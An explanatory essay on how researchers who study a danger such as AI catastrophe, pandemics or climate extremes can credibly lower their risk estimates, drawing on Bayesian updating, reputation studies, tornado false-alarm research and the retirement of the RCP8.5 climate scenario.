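# How researchers who study a danger can credibly lower their estimates of it

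## What makes a lower risk estimate believable?

A risk-focused research community is a group of researchers and organisations whose work, funding or reputation depends on studying a particular danger. Such communities exist for asteroid impact, engineered pandemics, climate extremes and catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). Much of what they provide to others is risk estimates, which are stated probabilities, or ranges, that a defined harm will happen by a defined date. Governments and funders rely on these estimates to decide what to pay for and what to forbid.

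Estimates should change as evidence comes in, and sometimes they should fall. This is awkward for researchers whose field exists because the danger looked serious. When they lower an estimate, outsiders may suspect that someone pressured them, or decide that the earlier alarm was hype. But outsiders have little reason to listen to researchers who would never lower their estimate whatever happened. A lowered estimate can also be wrong, leading people to take fewer precautions against a real danger. A credible update is a change of estimate that an outsider has good reason to attribute to evidence rather than to pressure or self-interest.

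AI is the hardest case because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. People in the field use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. There is no scientific way to determine this probability (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Estimates range from computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% to AI researcher Yann LeCun's effectively zero (Field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). Outsiders who cannot check an estimate have to judge a change in it by how it came about, starting with who is speaking.

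### Who ends up studying a danger

People who work on a risk are not a random sample of those able to judge it. People who find the danger serious apply for the jobs, those already inside hire people who share their sense of what matters, and those who stop finding the danger serious tend to leave. The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider called this pattern attraction-selection-attrition (AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework* gives a short account). Some studies using personality questionnaires have failed to find the attrition part, but belief in a danger seems more likely than personality to affect who leaves, since for many members the belief is the reason for having the job.

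Philip Trammell, quoted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), describes a subtler filter. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and the unconvinced leave. The rest hear a second round, and some of them leave too. How compelling an argument seems to someone is its true strength plus random error, so whether a person stays to the end depends partly on chance.

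Suppose 1,000 people start, and each of five rounds persuades 60% of those who hear it while the rest leave. About 130 people hear the last round, and 78 of them end up believing the claim. Those 78 can truthfully report that most people who heard the whole case believe it, and that whichever step a sceptic rejected, most people who heard that step accepted it. But 92% of the original 1,000 left, and these figures would be the same whether the claim was true or false.

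Raemon, a reader of Noosphere89's post, objected to it. Over about four years of reading critics of AI risk, Raemon had come to take the risk more seriously because the critics did not seem to address the main points. That is a fair reason to raise one's estimate, but a person who had passed through Trammell's filter would feel roughly the same way. Noosphere89 replied that the filter limits how much anyone can learn from the state of the argument.

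Field's survey roughly measures the gap in belief. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning credentials and got 111 responses. On a five-point scale of agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. The direction of the gap is unsurprising, but its size is uncertain because there were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

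Field also found that respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) were less inclined to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field suggests that scepticism may stem from unfamiliarity. But Trammell's filter would produce the same correlation, since people who reject the first argument don't go on to learn the terms.

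Random assignment could separate the two explanations. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from noise. This is weak evidence either way, because reading a short passage is a small intervention.

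Selection makes agreement among a community's members weaker evidence for their estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is too high. Volcanologists are also selected for taking volcanoes seriously, and that doesn't mean they overestimate the danger. Selection can also move a community's average without anyone changing their mind. Suppose five researchers put the risk at 20% and five put it at 4%, for an average of 12%. If three of the less worried leave, the average rises to about 15%. If a dozen newcomers with low estimates join instead, it falls. To find out whether evidence changed anyone's mind, an outsider should compare the same people's estimates before and after the evidence appeared.

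### What exactly has fallen

The same people can lower their estimate of a risk for four different reasons. For example, a family about to drive over a mountain pass might think there is a small chance of an accident. They may learn that the road is dry, so the hazard was smaller than they thought. They may reduce the risk by fitting winter tyres and slowing down. They may get most of the way home, so the dangerous period has nearly passed. Or they may decide that a scrape in a car park doesn't count as an accident, which changes the definition. Only the first reason bears on whether their original estimate was too high.

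An estimate of the risk of a catastrophe before a fixed date can fall substantially just because time passes. If a catastrophe has a steady 1% chance of striking each year, the chance that it strikes within 50 years is about 39%. After 25 years without a catastrophe, the chance that it strikes in the remaining 25 is about 22%, even though the yearly risk hasn't changed.

Differing definitions cause at least as much confusion, because "doom" has no agreed meaning. One contributor to *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, an online discussion of why some people's estimates are modest, gives a single-digit probability that AI systems will suddenly take over and quickly kill everyone, but a higher one for human extinction or disempowerment in general. Someone who quoted the broad figure one year and the narrow figure the next would appear to have become less worried without having changed their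 mind.

It is hard to tell a harmless technology from a dangerous one under good controls, because either can go a decade without an accident. If the controls are nearly perfect, that record is equally likely in both cases. Researchers can distinguish the two by measuring the hazard directly or by studying what happened in places where the controls lapsed. When the biochemist Paul Berg changed his mind about the recombinant DNA experiments he had once asked colleagues to pause, he concluded that the experiments themselves were less hazardous than he had thought, which is a stronger claim than that the safeguards had worked.

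Lowering a risk estimate and relaxing precautions are separate decisions, because the estimate may depend on those precautions. Suppose a danger would have a 10% chance of causing disaster if left alone, and safeguards stop four cases in five. The correct estimate is 2%, but if a minister takes that figure as permission to scrap the safeguards, the risk returns to 10%.

Policy need not change even when the risk really falls. If a precaution is worth a hundred times its cost when the risk is 10%, it is still worth fifty times its cost when the risk is 5%. Researchers can also recommend dropping a useless precaution without changing their risk estimate. Presenting a lower estimate and a looser policy as a single claim gives listeners reason to suspect that the researchers wanted to relax the policy before they lowered the estimate.

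### The average of tomorrow's estimates

Suppose the definition and the date have stayed fixed and the risk estimate has fallen. Whether the change makes sense depends on how it relates to what the person believed before. In Bayesian updating, the standard account of this relation, one starts with the odds of a hypothesis against its rival and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio when evidence arrives. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is true.

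In *Polarization is not standard Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst uses a coin that is equally likely to be fair or weighted to land heads 70% of the time. The coin is tossed once and lands heads. A fair coin does that with probability 0.5 and the weighted one with probability 0.7, so the odds that the coin is fair go from 1:1 to 5:7, a probability of about 41.7%. Had it landed tails, the odds would have been 5:3, or 62.5%.

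Before the toss, the chance of heads, allowing for both kinds of coin, is 60%. The two possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.6 × 41.7% + 0.4 × 62.5% = 50%, the same as the starting figure. For anyone who updates in the standard way, today's estimate must always equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. If you expect your later estimates of a danger to be higher on average than your present one, you already have a reason to be more worried and should raise your estimate now.

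In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith applies the rule to p(doom). He then worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI risk research, but wrote in a personal capacity. In his example, someone is 80% confident that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". Their p(doom) would be 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they say 10% because the model is still far away and nothing feels wrong yet, they are contradicting themselves.

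A bet makes the contradiction cost the person money. Suppose they tell themselves that even with a scary-smart GPT-6, they would put the probability of doom at only 20%. They would then happily agree now to sell a ticket for $30 if such a model arrives. The ticket pays $100 in case of doom, so they expect to value it at $20. If the model arrives and their estimate is actually 50%, they must sell for $30 a ticket they now value at $50.

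From the same rule comes a limit on how alarmed anyone should expect to become. Suppose a person at 10% thought it 60% likely that they would later be at 20% or more. Those futures alone would add at least 0.6 × 20% = 12% to the average. That already exceeds 10%, and no later estimate can go below zero to pull it back. So nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give the extreme version: a Bayesian can go from 5% to certainty only 5% of the time. (They build statistical audits of whole series of forecasts on the same property.)

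The limit is strictest for extreme estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the chance of AI doom at one in five million, though he later called even that too generous and doubts that such estimates make good sense. By Carlsmith's arithmetic, someone with that estimate should think there is at most a 0.01% chance that they will ever see evidence that raises it above 0.2%. Likewise, a pessimist at 99.99% should think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

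The limit is far looser for falls from a modest estimate. A group that puts the danger at 10% can coherently believe that its estimate will probably halve. The rule allows up to about a 95% chance of ending at 5% or lower, provided the remaining chance covers a jump to near certainty. If the danger probably isn't real, the evidence will probably lower the estimate. A community that expects this can announce it in advance. A later reduction would then match its prediction, and it wouldn't have to admit an error.

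The rule also forbids letting evidence raise an estimate but never lower it. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried researcher in 2018 who would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". Suppose a group puts a risk at 10% and sees a 20% chance of a test result that would raise its estimate to 30%. If that result doesn't appear, the group must lower its estimate to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Whenever an observation would have raised an estimate, its absence must lower the estimate, if only slightly when the observation seemed unlikely.

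### When drift is a warning sign

The expected change in a good estimate is zero, but the estimate can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that their confidence is about to rise. The 1% chance that it will fall to zero offsets the much likelier small rise.

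People should usually expect new evidence to move their estimates towards what they already think. Someone who considers AI doom unlikely should expect to grow calmer as the evidence arrives, and a sceptic who keeps getting more frightened needs to explain why. Carlsmith allows an exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. Suppose you are in a boat on a river and are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign halfway there. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. Most likely no sign appears, and the risk rises to 10%, although you still expect to live. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and probably survivable can reasonably expect to become more worried before becoming less so.

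Seeing no sign justifies raising the estimate only from 8% to 10%. A passenger who raises it to 50% has learned nothing new about the size of the waterfall since they were upstream, so either the original 8% or the new 50% is wrong.

The same test applies to reductions. Suppose a strong experimental result should lower a community's estimate from 20% to 5%, but the community moves to 14% that year, 9% the next and 5% the year after, with no further news. An outsider could have predicted the second and third cuts. People do tend to behave this way. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Slow reduction may feel prudent to the community, but outsiders see two years of cuts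 with no new evidence, which is also what they would see if the community were gradually giving in to political pressure.

Dorst has a different worry, about joining a group. His character Nathan has no political opinions. He is 50–50 on whether abortion is wrong and on whether guns increase safety, and he sees no connection between the questions. He is about to form views in a country where most people accept both claims or reject both. Suppose he sees at least a 40% chance of becoming at least 70% confident that both are true, and an equal chance of becoming that confident that both are false. Then he should expect to end up, on average, at least 56% confident that the claims are either both true or both false, up from 50% today. Standard Bayesian updating does not allow this foreseeable drift in his beliefs.

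Suppose a graduate student thinks some catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and is about to join an institute where nearly everyone ends up above 20%. If the people there know something the student doesn't, the student should move most of the way toward their estimate now. If the student doesn't move, the student probably suspects that the institute changes minds by some means other than evidence, and in that case the student's later estimate of 20% should be given less weight.

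Dorst thinks some of the drift may be rational, because people can be reasonably unsure what the rational opinion is. Standard models leave out this kind of uncertainty. But an outsider can't use it to tell which part of the drift is rational.

Carlsmith thinks people's estimates drift mostly because of their gut reactions. A distant danger feels abstract, as war does to a recruit surrounded by flags, who might sincerely say that the trenches will be terrible and still be shocked on arrival. Carlsmith's own estimates are an example. In 2021 he published a 5% estimate for AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. These figures implied that, faced with such machines, he would put the danger at only about 8%. On reflection he expected to be much more scared than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

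Being close to a danger can also distort a person's estimate of it. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once they are on board, but they should not raise it in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self more, because that self has more data. He insists that this also apply when his later self is less worried, so if he meets advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he had feared, he wants to count that as evidence.

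Carlsmith is also wary of using the arithmetic to attack people. Most people who give an estimate haven't worked out a probability distribution over their future estimates, and Grace suggests that a person may only be able to hold part of the evidence in mind at once, so the estimate changes with whatever is salient that day. If an old estimate was just bad, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and going straight to the better one, without adjusting the new figure to make the old one look reasonable. He suspects that the main obstacles to doing this are embarrassment, status and tribal loyalty.

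Discovering a mistake in earlier reasoning is a good reason to lower a risk estimate substantially, even without new evidence. Researchers who lower an estimate for this reason should say so, because outsiders who look for new data and find none will assume a less flattering explanation.

### Why an unwelcome verdict counts for more

A mechanic who tells a customer that the car needs no repair gives up a fee by saying so, which is a good reason to believe it. In *The value of biased information*, the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) formalised this idea for leaders and their advisers. He assumed only that the decision maker wants the best outcome and that advice is imperfect in a specified way. He showed that, under reasonable conditions, the decision maker should seek out advisers with a known slant, even when their advice is no cheaper and the slant has no value in itself. Myers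 (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. When an adviser known to favour a policy unexpectedly recommends against it, the leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not have conveyed.

Suppose a listener thinks a risk is equally likely to be low or high. A group inclined to alarm calls the risk low 30% of the time when it is low, and only 2% of the time when it is high. If the group calls the risk low, the likelihood ratio is 30/2 = 15, so the listener's odds go from 1:1 to 15:1 and their belief that the risk is low rises from 50% to about 94%.

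A group inclined to reassure might say "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. Because it is only about 1.6 times as likely to say "low" when the risk is low, its report would raise a listener's belief that the risk is low from 50% to about 61%. The same report from a neutral group that is right 80% of the time, whether the risk is low or high, would raise that belief to 80%.

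The alarmed group's "high" is weak evidence because the group says "high" 70% of the time even when the risk is low. Hearing it moves a listener only from 50% to about 58% belief in high risk, whereas a "high" from the reassuring group would move the same listener to 89%. The neutral group is the best of the three as a sole adviser. The alarmed group has an advantage only on the rare occasions when it unexpectedly says "low".

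The listener's 94% confidence depends on the group saying "low" only 2% of the time when the risk is high, not on the group's gloominess alone. That 2% would rise if a government, funder or employer that wants to hear "low" got the group to change some share of its "high" verdicts to "low", regardless of the truth.

| Share of "high" verdicts that pressure turns into "low" | Group says "low" when risk is low | Group says "low" when risk is high | Listener's belief in low risk after hearing "low" |
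|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% | 94% |
| 10% | 37% | 12% | 76% |
| 30% | 51% | 31% | 62% |
| 50% | 65% | 51% | 56% |

An alarmed group that gives way one time in ten loses a large part of its advantage over a reassuring one. At about three times in ten, its lower estimate is worth no more than the reassuring group's, and above that rate it is worth less.

Even if the group is entirely honest, a listener who thinks there is a 10% chance that it is under orders to say "low" regardless of the evidence will make the same calculation, and their belief will again stop at 76%. To gain the missing eighteen points, the listener has to be able to verify the group's honesty, which requires some idea of who was pressing the group, what its members stood to gain, and how it reached the number.

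A researcher's incentives can also change over a career, which affects how much weight their estimates deserve. Carlsmith has since moved to the AI company Anthropic, where he works on the constitution for its model Claude, according to Forethought's short biography, *Joe Carlsmith*. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he said he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the company's shares lose value, and he acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why he was taking equity at all, given that his evaluations might suggest that further training or deployment was unsafe. If he now published a lower estimate of AI risk, careful readers would have to give it less weight than if he had published the same estimate in 2023, however good his reasons were.

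Suppose the pressure runs in the other direction, from colleagues who dislike hearing "low", and the alarmed group withholds nine out of ten of its "low" verdicts, correct and mistaken alike. The group now says "low" 3% of the time when the risk is low and 0.2% of the time when it is high. The ratio is still 15, so a "low" from the group is as believable as before. But the group hardly ever says it, and its "high" now leaves the listener at about 51%, almost where they started.

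## What do scientists and organisations lose by withdrawing an alarm?

A researcher who comes to think a danger is smaller than the field believes may still keep quiet. Colleagues might think less of someone who was wrong, the public might ignore the next warning, funders might move their money elsewhere, and political opponents might use the new figure to discredit the whole field. Psychologists have tested the fear about reputation fairly well, and it looks exaggerated. The evidence on public trust is contradictory, and there is very little on funding. Opponents do exploit lowered estimates, as they did with climate research in 2026.

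### Admitting a mistake

Much of the evidence on reputation comes from psychology, where researchers have repeated many published experiments and often failed to get the original result. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek surveyed 4,786 US adults about an imaginary Researcher X who had published an interesting finding (*Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, 2016). Respondents rated X's ability and ethics, then rated both again for each of eight ways the story could continue.

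In some sequels, a second researcher repeated the study and failed to get the same result. X's ratings then fell slightly to moderately, and they fell further if X criticised the new study. But if X agreed that the original finding might be wrong, or ran a follow-up study to find out why the results differed, both ratings rose above their starting point. X's ethics rating rose more in these cases than when the second researcher confirmed the finding.

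In two other sequels, X repeated the study alone and the replication failed. The table gives the changes in units of standard deviation, which measures how widely respondents' ratings were spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| What happens after publication | Perceived ability | Perceived ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher confirms the finding | +0.27 | +0.28 |
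| X fails to repeat it and publishes the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X fails to repeat it and dismisses the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moves on to other questions without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Respondents judged X most harshly for moving on. This is a bad sign for any field that hopes to drop an old estimate by no longer mentioning it.

Ebersole and colleagues got similar answers from 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers, although the researchers were more forgiving of a colleague who moved on. The researchers also rated a scientist with boring but certain results as better and more ethical than one with exciting but uncertain results, but they expected the second scientist to get and keep a job more easily. They might therefore admire a colleague for admitting an error and still hire someone else.

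Respondents can easily be generous to an imaginary stranger, and those who compare several reactions side by side can easily spot the admirable one. Ebersole and colleagues also note that they did not test what happens when rival camps defend and attack a finding, as usually happens in arguments about catastrophic risk. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) cites survey evidence of the same kind as a sign that researchers' fears may be well-founded. Both views can be true, because a failed replication can hurt a scientist who then repairs the damage by responding well.

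Scientists seem to expect worse treatment than they would give. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce a finding. For some it was a finding of their own that they were proud of, and for others it was somebody else's. In the scenario, the original scientist then either admitted online to being wrong or stood by the finding.

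Fetterman and Sassenberg scored damage to a scientist's reputation from 1 (least) to 5 (most). Scientists who imagined their own finding failing expected an average of 2.87, while those judging someone else gave an average of 2.24. The judges gave 2.09 to a scientist who admitted the error and 2.38 to one who didn't. Admitting it helped most with suspicions about the original work, such as whether the scientist had used questionable methods (2.04 with an admission, 2.55 without). Scientists imagining their own case tended to think an admission would make colleagues more suspicious of the rest of their work, whereas the judges tended to expect less suspicion.

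The gap between 2.87 and 2.24 may overstate how wrong the scientists were. Those imagining their own failure were asked what "other scientists" would think, while the judges were asked what they themselves would think. If people believe they are kinder than their peers, the judges may have understated their own harshness. This doesn't affect the comparison between admitting and refusing, because the same kind of judge rated both. But the sample was mostly psychologists, many of whom came to the study through Twitter and may have been unusually keen on replication. The experiment also had no neutral condition, so it can't show whether a scientist who admits an error ends up worse off than one who never made it.

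Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, examined 667 retracted papers whose authors had only one retraction each, and tracked citations to 45,039 earlier papers by the same authors. They compared each earlier paper with others in the same field that had been cited at a similar rate. When someone else had reported the problem, the authors' earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of their yearly citations, and the loss grew to 12.5% after five years or more. When the authors had reported it themselves, Lu and colleagues detected no loss.

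The retracted paper lost more than 80% of its citations in the long run, whoever reported the problem. Reporting their own error therefore protected the authors' other work but not the paper they retracted. Self-reporting may not explain all of that protection, because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, authors who report their own errors may have made more innocent ones. A laboratory that mixed up two samples, for example, has more reason to come forward than one that invented its data.

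A bad result can keep circulating if no one formally withdraws it. *Self-correction in science*, a 2022 study of citations, found that retraction cut a paper's citations by more than half, and it cites other work suggesting that a failed replication has little or no effect. A risk estimate that new evidence has undermined could likewise remain in use for years if the people who published it never say they have changed their minds.

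### When a reversal looks like incompetence

Economists have a reason to doubt that people lose little by admitting error. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who makes a series of investment decisions while others watch and try to judge how competent the manager is. At first the manager exaggerates new information to look like a fast learner. Later the manager becomes too conservative and won't change course even when new information calls for it. Wanting to look competent is enough to cause this, even when the manager's pay includes no special penalty for failure.

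Reversing a forecast can damage a forecaster's reputation, even when the reversal is honest. Suppose half of all forecasters are good and half are poor. Good ones get their first call right 90% of the time and poor ones 60%, and everyone honestly reverses a wrong call later. Then 10% of good forecasters reverse, compared with 40% of poor ones. An observer who starts with a 50% chance that a forecaster is good should lower it to 20% after seeing a reversal and raise it to 60% after seeing none. Even an honest forecaster is therefore tempted to hide a wrong first call.

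In the survey by Ebersole and colleagues, X's perceived ability rose after X published a failure that nobody else had found, contrary to what this example predicts. Respondents may have taken the willingness to check as a sign of skill. But single wrong findings are common in psychology, and a researcher who has spent fifteen years warning about one danger has much more to lose if that claim is wrong. Senior people in a risk-focused research community may be in the position of Prendergast and Stole's old-timer, even if a junior colleague would lose nothing by changing their own mind.

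The penalty for reversing a forecast depends on how often good forecasters reverse theirs compared with poor ones. If both revised their views equally often, observers could learn nothing about a forecaster's ability from a revision. Asteroid tracking is close to this case, because trackers routinely revise impact odds as new observations come in. A researcher who gives a probability and explains what might change it is better protected than one who announces that a disaster is coming, because observers already expect the probability to change.

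### False alarms and public trust

Influential COVID-19 models from Imperial College London and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle greatly exaggerated outcomes such as daily deaths, according to *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* (2024). The errors made headlines, but some critics were angrier about how the modellers had handled and described their uncertainty. This criticism suggests that scientists can lose credibility by being overconfident as well as by getting a number wrong, though it doesn't show how many people stopped listening.

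Tornado researchers have come closer to measuring this. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to study casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They estimated that, other things being equal, a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. The national share of false alarms fell over the period, and they estimated that this reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

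Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached a very different conclusion using four surveys of about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States. They matched each person to the local record of warnings over the previous five years. The share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person reported taking protective action after a warning. On average, residents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, when the true figure for their counties was about 87%, and their guesses did not correlate with the local record.

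Respondents who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had taken action. When Lim and colleagues asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% agreed they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44% agreed they would be more critical of those warnings. Many reported relief and gratitude when no tornado came.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, help explain the disagreement. They interviewed people within a month of a severe storm and asked what they had done. Like Lim and colleagues, they found that perceptions of false alarms bore little relation to the local record. About 65% of people rated the frequency of local false alarms 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. But people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to shelter. In the team's statistical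 model, raising a county's share of false alarms by ten percentage points lowers the odds of sheltering, rather than doing nothing, by almost 40%. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about this result, which they believed was the first direct statistical evidence of such a link.

Frequent false alarms may change people's behaviour without changing their stated opinion of the warnings, so a survey of those opinions could easily miss the effect. Someone who has heard many sirens and never seen a tornado may be slower to react. The National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had desensitised many people in Joplin, Missouri, before a deadly tornado struck the city in 2011, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017).

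Lim and colleagues also had less chance of detecting an effect. Most of their counties had very high shares of false alarms, which left little variation to compare, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning in the five years had been false. The average county had only about 13 warnings, so luck accounts for much of the difference between counties. Even if every warning had the same 87% chance of being false, about one in six counties with 13 warnings would have only false alarms.

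The studies also measured different outcomes. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, including those of people who never heard or heeded a warning, while Lim and colleagues asked survivors what they remembered doing. Even a small drop in how many people take shelter could lead to deaths without showing up in a survey. But places with more false alarms may differ in other ways that Simmons and Sutter didn't account for. A modest effect on behaviour fits the three studies better than no effect, though none of them shows how large it is.

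These data don't measure the harm done by withdrawing a warning. Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service has no procedure for telling the public that a tornado warning was a false alarm, or why. Any harm in the data therefore comes from false alarms that nobody withdrew. People could see that no tornado had come, so staying silent did not protect the forecasters. A research community that warns of a catastrophe at some point this century can stay silent about a false alarm for much longer without the public noticing, so withdrawing the warning would tell people something they didn't already know.

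How an organisation worded its original warning may matter more than the decision to issue it. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a 2026 paper on volcanoes, says that people comply less with repeated warnings mainly when they take each one as a yes-or-no prediction, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk instead. The paper also notes that failures to warn before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism, while later assessments judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière justified even though the feared eruption did not follow. A forecaster worried only about reputation might therefore reasonably prefer a false alarm to a false reassurance.

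### Funding after the danger has gone

An organisation that raises money to fight one danger has less reason to exist when that danger shrinks. The best-known example is the March of Dimes, an American charity that President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. Its campaigns collected small donations from millions of people, and the money helped to pay for Jonas Salk's vaccine. In 1955 a huge trial showed that the vaccine worked, which meant the foundation would soon have little polio left to fight. It still had a national network of volunteers and a famous name, so in 1958 its leaders turned to birth defects, and the charity still exists today.

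The March of Dimes is an encouraging example for organisations whose skills and supporters can transfer to another problem. But it never had to say that it had exaggerated the danger of polio. It had helped to defeat a disease that everyone agreed was dangerous, so it could present the fall in risk as its own achievement. A group that concludes its danger was never very large cannot make that claim to its donors. The March of Dimes is also famous partly because it survived, and a charity that closed quietly after losing its cause would be much harder to find.

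An organisation that changes its mission can also lose credibility. If it finds a new emergency every time an old one fades, outsiders may suspect that it would have found one whatever the evidence was. Donors may not mind, but a government deciding how seriously to take the new emergency should. Money can push researchers towards withdrawing an alarm as well as towards keeping it, as biologists discovered when the alarm over recombinant DNA brought a threat of legislation that could have restricted their work.

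### How climate researchers dropped their worst case

Climate models can't predict how much coal, oil and gas people will burn, so modellers feed them scenarios. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback says each one answers a "what if" question. One scenario, RCP8.5, describes a future of very high emissions. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A later version, SSP5-8.5, kept this level of heating and added a more detailed story about population, economies and energy.

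Neither scenario came with a probability, so neither was a risk estimate. Modellers can have good reasons to study an unlikely future, since a strong warming influence makes the climate's response easier to see. The trouble began when people described RCP8.5 as the future the world was heading for. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a longstanding critic of the scenario, argues in *Fool Us Once* (2026) that this misuse started early and grew because nobody corrected the first mistakes. Climate scientists objected too, including Zeke Hausfather, who thinks climate change is a grave danger and had criticised the misuse for years.

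Their main objection concerned coal. In RCP8.5, coal use grows roughly fivefold by 2100, according to an article by Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells that Pielke quotes. Pielke, in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026), traces the criticism back to a 1995 paper by the environmental researcher Jesse Ausubel. Ausubel showed that the carbon released for each unit of energy had been falling since 1900, long before governments had climate policies, as cleaner fuels replaced dirtier ones. The growth in coal use in RCP8.5 would reverse that trend.

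The scenarios changed on a regular timetable. Hausfather (2026) explains in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that climate modelling groups run a coordinated set of simulations every few years so that they can compare results. The designers of the newest round, CMIP7, left out emissions as high as those in RCP8.5. Cockerill (2026) reported in *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario* that scientists now considered such high emissions "implausible".

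Yandell (2026), in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*, says that the revision partly reflects countries' progress in moving away from fossil fuels. Solar and wind power have become much cheaper, and many governments have adopted climate policies. These developments lowered expected emissions, but they don't show that earlier researchers were wrong to worry. The revision also corrects a bad assumption, a fivefold rise in coal use, which was doubtful even before these developments.

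Separating the two requires a third number, which is what a careful forecaster would have expected at the time if governments did nothing new. Suppose a scenario put emissions in 2100 at 100 units, but a careful forecaster would have said 70. After years of new policies and cheaper clean energy, the same forecaster now says 40. Of the 60-unit drop, 30 units are a correction to the original assumption and 30 come from changes in the world. In practice, the forecaster's original number is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the world in which governments did nothing new.

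It is hard to tell how much of the fall in clean energy prices was due to policy. Some of it came from subsidies and other policies, and some continued the trend that Ausubel had described. Someone who credits the whole fall to policy will conclude that the old scenario was a reasonable warning that people heeded, while someone who thinks it was all foreseeable will conclude that the scenario was absurd from the start. The scenario's assumption about coal supports at least part of the second view, because later policy cannot justify it.

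### What opponents did with it

In May 2025, a year before the new scenarios attracted attention, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that accused the previous administration of using scientific information misleadingly. The order gave RCP8.5 as an example. It said that the scenario assumed more coal use by the end of the century than estimates of recoverable reserves would allow, and that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome.

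That criticism was largely fair, and scientists had made it first. One of the order's remedies also sounds sensible. According to a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, agencies must be open about the assumptions behind the scenarios they use and how likely those scenarios are. But in the order, a valid complaint about one scenario became part of the case for political control over government science in general. *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, objected that the order let a political appointee decide when findings needed correcting and discipline the people responsible. The order contained nothing to stop political interference before scientists released their findings. E&E News, in *Trump takes aim at federal research requirements*, reported that it also removed Biden-era protections against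 political interference.

On 16 May 2026, after the new scenarios came out, Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE!" and claimed that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. He presumably meant the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) pointed out in *Factcheck* that the IPCC neither develops nor owns the scenarios and had published nothing calling any of them wrong. Trump also treated a "what if" scenario as a failed prediction.

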